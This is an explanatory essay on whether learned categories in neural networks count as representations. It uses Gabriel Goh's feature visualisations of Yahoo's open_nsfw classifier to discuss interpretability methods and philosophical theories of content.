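# Whether learned categories in neural networks count as representations of the machine's perspective

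## The question and the case that raised it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People mostly use these networks to sort or produce photographs, speech and text. During training, a network also comes to treat certain inputs alike in ways that nobody asked for, and many of these groupings match no human concept. Some researchers think the groupings are representations, meaning internal states that stand for something, and a few speak of the machine's own perspective on the world. Others think they are by-products of the data or the method, with nothing in them to interpret.

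A small experiment from 2016 shows what the disagreement is about. On 30 September of that year, Yahoo released open_nsfw, a free program for spotting pictures that are "not safe for work", or NSFW (The Register, 2016). It gives each picture a score between 0 and 1. Yahoo explained in the *open nsfw* documentation that the program covered only pornography, and advised users to treat pictures scoring below 0.2 as very likely safe and those scoring above 0.8 as very likely NSFW.

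Within weeks Gabriel Goh, whom Active Archives' *NSFW “dreams”* (2016) introduced as a PhD researcher, had used the program to generate pictures. In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* (2016), he used a technique called feature visualisation to search for pictures that would push the score to its extremes. The highest-scoring pictures were plainly pornographic. The lowest-scoring ones showed hills and streams with "a distinct pastoral quality", a surprisingly specific result given that pornography has no obvious opposite. A reporter describing the same experiment in UC Santa Barbara's *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2020) thought that most of the pictures looked like cliffs or dams.

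### How a network comes by categories nobody specified

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. The neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the pixels of the picture, and each later one works on the activations of the layers before it. A classifier is a network whose last layer indicates which label fits the picture. Open_nsfw is a small classifier, but Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1* still lists 5,944,514 adjustable numbers.

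Training sets those numbers. The engineers run a batch of pictures through the network, compare each score with the label a person gave the picture, and calculate for every weight what small change would bring the scores closer to the labels. They make all the changes at once and repeat this with the next batch. Yahoo's engineers trained their network twice, first on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and then on their own pictures, with pornographic ones as positive examples and safe ones as negative examples.

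The training procedure doesn't specify what the neurons between the pixels and the output should respond to. They can respond to any pattern that helps bring the score closer to the labels. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) discusses a network that other researchers had trained to distinguish 205 kinds of places. Its labels named only places, yet neurons in its middle layers had come to respond to particular objects. One responded to both television screens and people on television. This grouping makes some sense, but no one would have put it on a list of labels.

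For each input, the activations of one layer are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, called the network's latent space. Training moves these points until inputs that the network should treat the same way lie close together. A learned category is roughly a region or a direction in that space.

Goh's method needed a second network, an image generator, which turns a list of numbers into a picture. Goh used a generator trained on unrelated photographs. His search adjusted the numbers going into it, so every candidate picture was one the generator could produce.

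### Why hills?

Part of the answer lies in the last step of the calculation. Open_nsfw ends in two neurons. The activation of one goes up with pornography. The activation of the other goes up, as Goh discovered, with rolling hills and running brooks. Call the two activations n and s. The network combines them with the softmax formula:

score = eⁿ / (eⁿ + eˢ)

The score depends only on the difference between n and s. It is 0.5 when they are equal and about 0.02 when s is four higher. So a picture can score low because it contains nothing pornographic, or because it contains a lot of whatever raises s. Random pictures from the generator, which Goh thought looked mostly like abstract art, already scored low, and the search reached even lower scores by adding landscape.

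Goh considered this a fair rule of thumb, since few pornographic pictures have a landscape painting for a background. He also found that scenery lowers the score but doesn't determine it. Using a network trained to recognise places, he generated images of beaches that open_nsfw scored at 0.04 or less, and others, with explicit shapes worked into the scenery, that it scored at 1.

Goh's only explanation for why the second neuron responds to hills is that the scenery is "likely an artifact of the negative examples". This is a guess, and a UC Santa Barbara article later expanded it, saying that the programmers had probably used pictures of cliffs as negative examples to help the system work better. Goh never claimed that anyone chose landscapes on purpose. Training would have had the same effect if outdoor photographs were simply more common among the safe images than among the others. Yahoo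 declined to release the pictures because of what they showed, so nobody outside the company can check either version. The network's earlier training on ImageNet, whose categories include cliffs and dams, may also have played a part, since the network could have carried those patterns over. That would not explain why the patterns count as evidence of safety, but it might explain why cliffs appeared and office furniture did not.

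### Two readings of the same pictures

The reporter for UC Santa Barbara generously concluded from cases like this one, in their own words, that the bizarre categories networks create "actually function and produce a coherent output". The article's subject, Fabian Offert, then a doctoral student in media arts at the university, made the bolder claim that a network is an artificial perception with a very different perspective on the world from ours. His reason was that single neurons often respond to mixtures of features. A neuron for umbrellas, for example, seemed to respond to drooping shapes but also to human figures and cool colours. He added that the pictures also reveal the perspective of the people who built the machine.

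The reason doesn't fully support the conclusion. A neuron with a mixed response may just be the wrong thing to look at, as Offert himself suggested. A network full of such neurons could still, as a whole, group pictures much as people do.

The opposing view starts from Goh's word "artifact". An artifact is a pattern that comes from the data collection, the network's processing or the inspection tool, and does not necessarily describe the thing under study. On this view, the hills come from Yahoo's collection of photographs, so it would be a mistake to ask what they mean in the network.

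The category's usefulness doesn't settle the dispute, because artefacts can be useful too. If Goh guessed right, the hills are an artefact that helped to sort Yahoo's pictures. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has built an account of artefacts around useful patterns like this.

Three years before the university's article, Offert had taken a more cautious line. In *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017), he called the internal states of networks "non-concepts" because they have no equivalent in ordinary experience and people can describe them only in terms of what they are not. He argued that any picture of such a state has been translated twice. Whoever makes the picture must first reduce a space of very many dimensions to the two or three that people can see, then make the result resemble a natural photograph, because an unconstrained search produces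 meaningless noise. The picture therefore expresses the internal state in terms of photographs and does not show the state itself.

Offert's clearest example comes from programs that place words in a latent space and solve analogies there, such as what is to "woman" as "king" is to "man". The program's answer is a point in that space. Usually no word sits exactly at that point, so the program returns the nearest words in order of distance, and the point has no name. Open_nsfw looked to Offert like a similar case, with one difference. "Not pornography" has only ever been defined by what it excludes, but he inferred from Goh's guess that someone at Yahoo had given it a positive definition by filling it with pastoral landscapes, and so had built a particular human taste into the program.

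The idea confuses lacking a positive definition with lacking a name. "Not pornography" can be put into words, though it has no positive definition. The point between two words has no name, but it isn't defined by negation, and one can say exactly where it lies. Later work also suggests that a learned negation can be quite easy to describe. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Among the 32,000 parts, they found some that they named "Elsewhere" concepts. One of these is active all over a picture of a rabbit except on the rabbit, and becomes inactive when the researchers mask the rabbit out. No everyday word covers this, but it can be described as "a rabbit is in the picture,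 but not here". So the lack of a word is weak evidence that humans can't describe a category.

### Where artefacts come from

The charge of artefact can mean at least three different things, and they do different amounts of damage.

Goh's guess is that the hills may come from a fault in the data. A similar, well-known problem is the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. A network shows the effect when it gives right answers for wrong reasons, such as an irrelevant mark on the pictures. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) also documents it in networks trained without task-specific labels, so careless labelling cannot be the only cause.

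The pattern may also come from the network's construction. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models of various sizes and replaced their trained weights with random numbers. They fitted sparse autoencoders to both versions, had another language model describe what each part of the autoencoders responded to, and tested how well the descriptions identified the text that activated that part. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random networks did about as well as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that text has its own structure, which even a random network preserves or sharpens. Such a pattern can be described in words even though the network did not learn it. The trained networks still differed in one way, because their parts became less tied to single words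 from layer to layer, which did not happen in the random networks. Training therefore adds something that a good score on the description test does not detect.

The fault may instead lie with the sparse autoencoder, the tool used to inspect the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze some components of their autoencoders at random values, so those components could not learn from the model under study. The partly frozen versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. In a second test, the researchers built artificial data from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, though they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The "Elsewhere" concepts also came from an autoencoder, so the same doubt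 applies to them. However, the masking test supports Fel and colleagues, and it does not depend on how readable the concepts look.

The image generator in Goh's experiment might be biased towards landscapes. Nguyen and colleagues, who devised the method, tested for this kind of bias by training networks on a thousand ordinary categories and a thousand altered ones, in which they had cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them, swapped the colours, or blurred everything. The same generator then produced jumbled, miscoloured or blurry pictures for the neurons trained on altered photographs, and mostly normal ones for the rest. This is good evidence that the pictures reflect what the neuron responds to, but it is weaker for open_nsfw. The pictures got worse as the network under study grew less like the one behind the generator, and open_nsfw belongs to the ResNet family, the least similar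 that Nguyen and colleagues tried. Still, Goh's random pictures looked like abstract art, not hills, so the scenery probably does come from open_nsfw, though the generator may well determine whether it is a brook or a dam.

### Four claims in one

When people argue over whether a category like Goh's hills "means something", they may have any of four claims in mind.

1. The category carries information. Someone who knew only the neuron's activation could say something about the picture with better than chance success. For the hills this is likely, though only Yahoo's pictures could show how much.

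2. The network uses the category. Information can sit in a network without making any difference to what comes out. The second neuron of open_nsfw enters the score through the formula above, so here the claim is true by construction. For a neuron in a middle layer somebody has to show it.

3. The category has determinate content, meaning that there is a fact about what it says of the picture, so that it can be wrong. Suppose a pornographic picture taken in front of a waterfall sends s up. If the neuron stands for "safe for work", it has made a mistake. If it stands for "scenery", it is right. The training labels favour the first reading and Goh's pictures favour the second.

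4. The category belongs to a perspective of the machine's own. It would have to be part of the system's own way of dividing up and relating what it receives, and not just a copy of the habits of Yahoo's editors. Stronger versions require that the system have some access to this way of seeing, or that it have experiences.

The reporter's remark that the categories are functional supports the first two claims, that they carry information and that the network uses it. It does not support the third, about content, because a neuron can play the same role in the formula whether it stands for safety, for scenery or for nothing. If the hills are an artefact of Yahoo's choice of photographs, they can still carry information and the network can still use them, so the objection raises doubts only about content and perspective. If they are an artefact of the generator, all four claims would fail, because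 open_nsfw would contain no such category.

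## Philosophical accounts of when an internal state represents something

The usual starting point is correlation. Smoke goes with fire, so a person who sees smoke has reason to call the fire brigade, and a neuron whose activation rises with landscapes is the same kind of clue about a picture. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the strength of such a link as mutual information:

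I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, roughly how surprising its value is on average, and H(X|Y) is how surprising it still is to someone who knows Y. In an invented example, half the pictures in a collection are safe, and s is the output neuron of open_nsfw whose value rises with rolling hills. It is high for nine in ten of the safe pictures and one in ten of the pornographic ones. Knowing whether s is high reduces the uncertainty about whether a picture is safe from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so s carries about 0.53 bits of information about safety.

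Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it, because s would also carry information about many things it doesn't represent. Scenery correlates with daylight, daylight with fine weather, and fine weather with what the photographer was wearing, so s would carry some information about the photographer's clothes. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink the factory had available, but we wouldn't say the map represents the ink. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so if s carries half a bit about hills, hills carry half a bit about s, even though hills don't represent s.

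Finding information in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Researchers often look for such information with a probing classifier, a small program they train to predict some property from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, calls it "less obvious" what anyone can infer from a successful probe.

Many machine-learning researchers use an even weaker standard and call any intermediate activation a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Yetman quotes, complained that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Under this standard, every neuron in open_nsfw is a representation by definition.

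### What a state has to do besides correlate

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, keeps the correlation condition and adds a second. On his account, a part of a network represents a concept if it meets both. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the network's predictions (functional role). For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve sums it could solve before. Freiesleben is describing how scientific models represent things, rather than how minds do. The m in Newton's law of gravity represents mass in the same sense, because a larger m leads to a larger predicted pull.

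The photographer's coat fails this test, since it has no role in the score for anyone to take away.

Yetman sets four conditions that together are enough for representation, though perhaps not all are necessary. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. "Exploit" excludes accidental uses. Someone who can use a map of Toronto only to mop up spilled milk can't exploit its information about the streets. "Robust" means that the behaviour would survive small changes in the conditions, including changes that never happen. A navigator's map doesn't represent its own ink, because nothing the navigator does is related to ink.

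The philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes a third proposal in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). For a pattern of activations to represent a property, she requires that the pattern carry information about the property, that the system use this information to perform its task, and that the pattern be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. To show why error matters, she imagines that BERT, a language model tuned to spot bad grammar, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A natural explanation is that BERT has treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation, whether or not it is true, makes sense only if some state inside BERT can be wrong about a word. Harding calls a state incorrect if the rest of the system, using it in the usual way, processes the input as though the input had a property it lacks.

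Yetman rejects the misrepresentation requirement because the same representation can lead to success or failure depending on how the system uses it. A driver who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map. A map that gets the highways right and everything else wrong works well for someone who never leaves the highway.

These examples show that being right and succeeding can occur separately, but not that a representation can be neither right nor wrong. The upside-down map is still accurate, and the side streets on the highway map are still wrong. The driver who holds the map upside down is, however, a problem for Harding's definition of an incorrect state, which assumes a usual way of using the state. If this driver has never held the map any other way, it is hard to say what the usual way is without saying what the map is for.

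### Can training give a state a job?

Several philosophers explain representation by appeal to a system's history. According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, representations are internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact with one another in the service of some task or function. Stabilising processes such as natural selection and learning explain why such states exist. Shea calls this account varitel semantics. As Harding summarises it, a task function is something the system does robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised, and a state has content when it correlates with something and the correlation helps explain how the system performs that function.

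Ruth Millikan's older theory also appeals to what a state is for. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantic, and Harding notes that they differ over whether to emphasise the state's producer or its consumer, the part of the system that acts on the state. Karen Neander emphasised the producer, so the state's content is roughly whatever the producer has the job of responding to. Millikan emphasises the consumer, so the content is roughly whatever must be true for the consumer to do its job in the normal way.

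At first sight neural networks suit these theories better than animals do. Nobody wrote down what evolution was selecting for, but engineers choose the measure of error that training reduces, and for open_nsfw one can work out what it did to s. Assume that Yahoo used cross-entropy, the standard measure for networks with a softmax output. Label each pornographic picture 1 and each safe picture 0. For every picture, training then pushes s in proportion to

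score − label

A safe picture that scores 0.3 pushes s up by 0.3, while a pornographic picture with the same score pushes it down by 0.7. The push weakens as the score approaches the label. The formula has no term for hills or brooks, so if training gave s a function, it was to be high for pictures labelled safe and low for the others.

Training always pushes n, the pornography neuron, and s by equal amounts in opposite directions, because only the difference between them affects the score. Strictly speaking, then, training gave the function to the pair, and there is no particular value that s alone should have reached.

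Harding raises another difficulty. Developers often train a model in stages with different measures of error, so it isn't obvious which stage supplies the function. Open_nsfw was trained this way. Its two output neurons must date from the training on Yahoo's pictures, since the earlier task needed a thousand outputs. But a neuron in an earlier layer might have learned to respond to cliffs because that helped the network label them, and later have become useful for a different reason. One could say that the neuron still represents cliffs, or that its content changed when its function did.

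A more radical objection uses Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being that comes into existence by chance and has no past. If content depends on evolutionary history, Swampman has no thoughts about anything. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, counts this as a failure of such theories. The equivalent here would be a random number generator that happened to produce all of open_nsfw's weights. The resulting network would score each picture exactly as Yahoo's program does, but on a strictly historical account its s would mean nothing. Some will find that absurd, while others may think it is to be expected if meaning depends partly on purpose, and the example doesn't force either conclusion.

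Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies Millikan's theory of language to the words that language models produce, and argues that they have meaning because they belong to a language that existed before the model. This account doesn't require a purpose inside the machine. It could help show that open_nsfw's score has meaning, because Yahoo's documentation explains the score to users, but it can't do the same for s, which belongs to no language.

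### Safe, scenery or texture

These conditions don't always determine what a state represents, even when it meets all of them. In Yahoo's collection, "safe" and "contains no nudity" may have applied to almost the same pictures. If Goh's guess is right, many of those pictures also showed scenery, which has distinctive textures such as leaves and rippled water. So s could represent safety, the absence of nudity, scenery, or those textures.

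Knowing that a stimulus activates an internal state does not settle which feature of the stimulus the state represents, an old problem in philosophy and a practical one in neuroscience. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, gives the example of a photograph of a natural scene on a computer screen, which strongly activates V1, the first visual area of the cortex. That activation alone does not show whether V1 detects pictures on screens, natural scenes, complicated images in general, or simple edges and patches of colour. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, raises the same problem for machines. Where people see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of reference, and adds that automatic labelling makes the problem worse, because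 a program that chooses from a fixed list of concepts will return the best available label even when the right one is missing.

Part of this is ordinary ignorance, and experiments can reduce it. Neuroscientists separate features that usually occur together, as they did with a region of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Almost everyone is an expert on faces, so the region might have been responding to expertise. Gauthier and colleagues, whose work Poldrack describes, showed pictures to car experts and bird-watchers and found that the region also responded to the things they were experts on. (Other researchers later found that activity there could distinguish cats, scissors and chairs, so the argument went on.)

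Anyone can do the same with open_nsfw, since the program is public. Goh came close with his sexually explicit beaches, but their score of 1 shows only that n was far above s. If s stayed high on those beaches, it was responding to the scenery, and if it fell, it was responding to something closer to safety. Finding out would require recording the two neurons separately, preferably with real photographs. Cutting landscapes into small squares and shuffling them would help to separate scenery from texture, because shuffling preserves the texture but not the landscape. Freiesleben cites evidence that networks are more likely to rely on complex textures than on shapes, so texture is a serious possibility.

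Suppose these tests showed that s rises with a certain leafy texture wherever it occurs. That would leave open whether s stands for the texture or for "safe", and more photographs wouldn't settle the question, because we would expect the same activations either way. The following table shows how each account applies to s and to the earlier example of a pornographic picture taken in front of a waterfall.

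| Account | What s stands for | The waterfall picture |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone | Everything that goes with s, including daylight and coats | No such thing as a mistake |
| Freiesleben | "Safe" and "scenery" both qualify if real photographs of each raise s | The two conditions don't decide |
| Yetman | Again both, since the score varies with each of them | The four conditions don't decide |
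| Harding | Whichever property the researcher tests, if the network uses information about it | A mistake about safety, but not about scenery |
| Shea | Probably "safe" | A mistake |
| Millikan | "Safe", which is what the score's users need to be true | A mistake |
| Neander | The visible pattern that the network learned to respond to | Correct, if the pattern is there |

Shea's row needs some defence, because the correlation between s and scenery also helps to explain how open_nsfw sorts pictures. It helps only because scenery correlates with safety, however, and Shea looks for the information that explains success directly. For an output neuron, that is information about safety. A neuron in the middle of the network, which supplies evidence to later layers, might well represent scenery instead.

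Millikan and Neander would disagree about s even if they had Yahoo's complete collection of photographs and a record of every training step. Whether s has determinate content depends partly on which theory of content is right, so interpretability research alone can't be expected to settle the question. The disagreement doesn't show that s has no content. Philosophers have the same disagreement about animals.

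### Doing without representations

Some writers prefer to avoid the problem by claiming less for networks. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, doubts that networks have concepts, even on a modest view of what concepts are. He borrows the example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The first dog plausibly has separate concepts, because it can combine them in different ways. Another modest view, which grew out of experiments with a parrot called Alex, requires a small set of contrasts. To have a concept of one colour, an animal needs a concept of another colour and of at least two properties of a different kind, such as two shapes, which it can combine with the colours. The output of open_nsfw falls far short of that standard, because it has only one contrast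 and nothing to combine it with.

Boge is also cautious about richer networks, attributing to them only functional concept proxies. These are internal structures that give a network abilities like those that concepts give people, or better ones, but that fail in certain circumstances in ways that show they are only proxies. His reasons are that networks make peculiar mistakes and that there is little evidence they are conscious. Consciousness matters because conscious images sometimes serve part of a concept's function, as when someone draws a conclusion by picturing a triangle.

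A representationalist can accept nearly all of this. Yetman and Harding write about states of parts of a system, such as a map in a rat's brain, which need not be conscious or belong to any concept. Even if Boge is right that s isn't a concept of safety or of hills, it may still represent one of them. He also believes that proxies are not always by-products and are a major reason for networks' success. He worries about cases in which a network succeeds by following a real feature of the data that no human has a concept for. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem, the reverse of the Clever Hans effect.

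In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) separates functional representation, a state's having effects on behaviour or helping to reach a goal, from relational representation, a model's resembling or corresponding to the thing it models. He thinks it trivial that networks represent in the functional sense, but doubts that their inner parts represent in the relational sense. In a simple regression equation, nearly every term corresponds to something in the world. The lattice gas, which physicists have used to simulate flowing liquids with points moving on a grid, is at the other extreme. Its overall behaviour is useful, but anyone who took the grid for a description of water would be badly misled. Duede places neural networks near the lattice gas, because their inputs and outputs stand for things but there is no good general reason to believe that the neurons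 in between stand for particular parts of the world.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also treats networks as scientific models and concludes that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have constructed. By analogy, open_nsfw as a whole would represent Yahoo's idea of an acceptable picture.

Duede's objection that functional representation is trivial holds only if any cause of the output counts as a representation. Under Yetman's conditions, a state can carry information about something without representing it, as the map does with ink. As for relational representation, opacity prevents anyone from checking directly whether a network's inner parts correspond to anything, but, as Duede admits, it doesn't show that they correspond to nothing. His argument is a good reason not to assume that a neuron has a meaning just because it exists,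 but it leaves open what a successful investigation of a particular neuron might find.

The most sweeping of the deflationary views is that networks only estimate conditional probabilities. Freiesleben argued for a version of it with colleagues in 2022, and he still asks whether networks aren't simply estimators of this kind. For a classifier, the best possible prediction depends only on how probable each label is given the input. The two neurons of open_nsfw even have a neat interpretation on this view:

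n − s = ln(score / (1 − score))

If the score is a good estimate, n − s is the logarithm of the odds that Yahoo would have labelled such a picture pornographic, and we can say this without mentioning hills.

This view also gives a reason to distrust Goh's pictures. Freiesleben points out that the best predictor is fixed only for inputs that can occur in the data. For other inputs, training does not determine the answer, and the network must extrapolate. Goh's pictures came from a generator, while Yahoo's collection contained photographs, so the hills may partly reflect how open_nsfw behaves on inputs for which training never corrected it. Testing s on real landscapes would show how much of the effect is due to this.

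Objecting that a network has no representations because it only estimates probabilities confuses what the network does with how it does it. Two programs could estimate identical probabilities, one by looking up stored answers and the other by working them out. Yetman uses two experiments to argue that language models don't always look answers up. Li and colleagues trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible games. In tests that included the missing games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99 per cent for a model trained without the gap. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the codes and names were paired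 at random. When they rotated the whole colour space, which made the individual pairs new but kept the relations between colours the same, the right name was in the top three 36 per cent of the time.

A sceptic can answer that the models retrieve approximate matches. Yetman illustrates this with a translation program that compares pairs of letters. The program has no entry for "kitty", but the word shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the program outputs *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a program still compares inputs with stored representations, in this case of spelling. Even so, showing that a network has representations does not show that they are about kittens, because they may be of something quite superficial. The same program would also translate "kitchen" as *chaton*, because it shares "ki", "it" and "en" with "kitten".

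Poldrack argues more generally that networks must pick up some of the structure of the world. His example is a greyscale photograph of his cat. It has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible shades each, which allows for 256 to the power of 1,542,984 different pictures, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. A system couldn't learn to recognise objects if it treated all of these as equally likely and unrelated, so it needs a bias towards the regularities of real scenes. Freiesleben adds that developers regularly reuse parts of one network for another task, as Yahoo did, which would hardly work if those parts had learned only the quirks of one collection. Both arguments make it likely that open_nsfw contains some states that reflect more than Yahoo's photographs, but they don't show that s is one of those states.

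### Content that people can't express

Every candidate so far for what s stands for has been an ordinary English phrase, but the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think it need not be. In *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021), they imagine a program called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes the number a judgement of her creditworthiness. She can't tell from the calculation alone, since the same network, trained on different data, might have ended up guessing people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer outside the network, partly in its causal history. They believe existing theories of this kind need adjustment, because philosophers designed them around human speakers.

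Cappelen and Dever (2024) go further in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports and GPS traces, and it identifies a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, or it might fit no human category, so that no word or combination of words expresses it. In a stranger case, a map-making system keeps redesigning its methods until its maps mix space, time and politics in ways no person can follow.

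Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that even a determined translator could always find human equivalents for an AI system's categories. The translator may recognise that the system is sorting things intelligently but find that no human category sorts them the same way. And the philosophical methods for translating an unknown language start from the speaker's beliefs, desires or rational actions, which an AI system may not have. Cappelen and Dever are still optimistic that people can manage without exact equivalents. People can look for a human content that is similar, overlaps or plays a comparable role, much as "I am in pain" can stand in for "ouch" although it reports the pain and "ouch" expresses it. They can also try to learn the new category and use it themselves.

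Cappelen and Dever argue separately that AI systems may have alien rules of meaning. Metasemantics is the study of what makes things mean what they do, and they hold that the answer is contingent and may be different for AI systems. This raises the further question of what makes one answer right for people and another for machines. A similar question then arises about the answer to that one, and Cappelen and Dever accept that the series has no end.

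Eklund finds this suspicious because, if each level determines the one below it, meaning rests on an infinite chain of dependence, which many philosophers think impossible. He suggests a simpler arrangement, in which narrower theories of meaning for particular languages are instances of one general theory for all possible languages. If so, an odd machine would show that the general theory must be broader than philosophers assumed, but Swampman, a perfect copy of a person, had already shown that. Eklund also thinks Swampman is the better example, since it's easy to believe that such a copy has thoughts, whereas people may talk of content in AI systems only because it is convenient.

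Eklund is more sympathetic to alien content, though he distinguishes two kinds. Some cases resemble Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things observed before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. "Grue" is still a predicate, a word that is true of some things and not of others, and Eklund doesn't count a language as alien just because it has such words. A properly alien language would be built from parts unlike names and predicates, or would replace sentences with something that describes the world without being true or false. He believes such languages are possible but warns that the matter is complicated.

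By Eklund's standard, the learned categories in this dispute are mostly not very exotic. If s stands for some unnamed mixture of hills, water and soft light, it is at worst like "grue". The most exotic content in open_nsfw is the logarithm of the odds, since Cappelen and Dever mention that an AI system might express constraints on probabilities instead of ordinary claims. But even that content can be written in one line of algebra.

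None of the criteria for representation mentions a speaker, so an internal state might have content that nobody can put into words. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, and notes that which concepts are human changes over time. "Smartphone" wasn't a human concept a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had ideas about hunting that nobody understands now. It would be odd if a state inside a machine gained or lost its content whenever people's vocabulary changed.

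Content that people cannot state is hard to test for. Harding's method starts with a list of labels for the property being tested, and other methods need a set of examples that somebody has already recognised as belonging together. If people can learn a category only by studying what the network groups together, they cannot tell when the network has sorted something wrongly, so they have no evidence that it can misrepresent anything.

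They would need an outside check. The early deaths provide one, because if the system detects its mysterious factor in a town and people there keep living as long as before, something is wrong with the detection, even if nobody can say what the factor is. For s, the only outside check is Yahoo's labels, and they check whether a picture is safe, which anyone can put into words.

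## Images and words that look coherent

Learned categories often produce pictures that make sense to people, and the UC Santa Barbara reporter took this as a sign that the categories are more than noise. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When people use a learned category to make pictures, the pictures are coherent, meaning that they are recognisable and stay much the same over repeated runs.
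2. The category is what makes them coherent.
3. A category that makes pictures coherent stands for something.
4. So the learned category stands for something.

The first premise is often true. The third is doubtful, because coherent pictures of hills would fit "safe", "scenery" and "leafy texture" equally well. The second is the one that evidence can test. The pictures people see depend on much besides the category, including the program that draws them, the wording of the request and the person who decides which ones to publish.

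### From noise to a picture

Goh's hills came from feature visualisation. Olah and colleagues, whose article *Feature Visualization* (2017) did much to make the method popular, describe its purpose as finding out what a network, or part of one, is looking for. The basic procedure, activation maximisation, is simple. A program starts with a picture of random coloured dots, feeds it to a trained network and records the activation of one neuron, a. It then calculates how a would change if each pixel changed slightly, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises a, and starts again with the new picture:

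new picture = old picture + step size × rate at which a rises with each pixel

Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

After enough steps the picture activates the neuron very strongly, but to a person it still looks like static. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) ran the procedure on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and got a picture with no pepper in it, which they call a "rubbish example". Such a picture is a kind of adversarial example, an input altered or built so that a network classifies it in a way people would not. Visualising a neuron and making an adversarial example are so similar that Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*,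 use activation maximisation for both.

Researchers constrain the search to get a recognisable picture, a practice they call regularisation. They may blur the picture between steps, shift it at random so that only patterns that survive the shift keep growing, or smooth out sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. In a 2020 article, Fabian Offert and Peter Bell reported running 2,000 steps at each of three picture sizes and applying a smoothing filter every 20 steps, so each finished picture had been filtered about 300 times.

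The generator that Goh borrowed from Nguyen and colleagues is a stronger constraint, because a network trained to produce photograph-like images can hardly produce static. In the original version, the search adjusts 4,096 numbers instead of the pixels. Some newer methods steer diffusion models with written prompts. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that describing a picture in words always loses information, and that constraints designed by hand "may introduce external biases".

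### Does legibility hide the network?

Offert and Bell think the bias is unavoidable. They extend Offert's earlier point about translation, arguing that the more legible a visualisation is, the less it shows of how the network itself represents the visual world. In their view, the static is probably the closest picture of what a neuron has learned, but people can't make sense of it. Each constraint makes the picture more readable by replacing some of the network's tendencies with human ones, and a generator replaces the most.

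They are right that somebody has to make the images legible, but it's less clear that the static is more faithful. The static activates the neuron most, but it is nothing like the photographs the network learned from, so Freiesleben's worry about extrapolation applies to it even more than to Goh's pictures. An unconstrained search may show how the network responds to inputs it never normally receives, which is different from how it represents a fence.

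Offert and Bell didn't measure the trade-off, and some evidence counts against a strict version of it. The shuffled and miscoloured pictures in Nguyen and colleagues' test show that a constrained picture can still preserve something about the neuron. Offert and Bell rely on this too when they later use legible visualisations to look for oddities in ImageNet.

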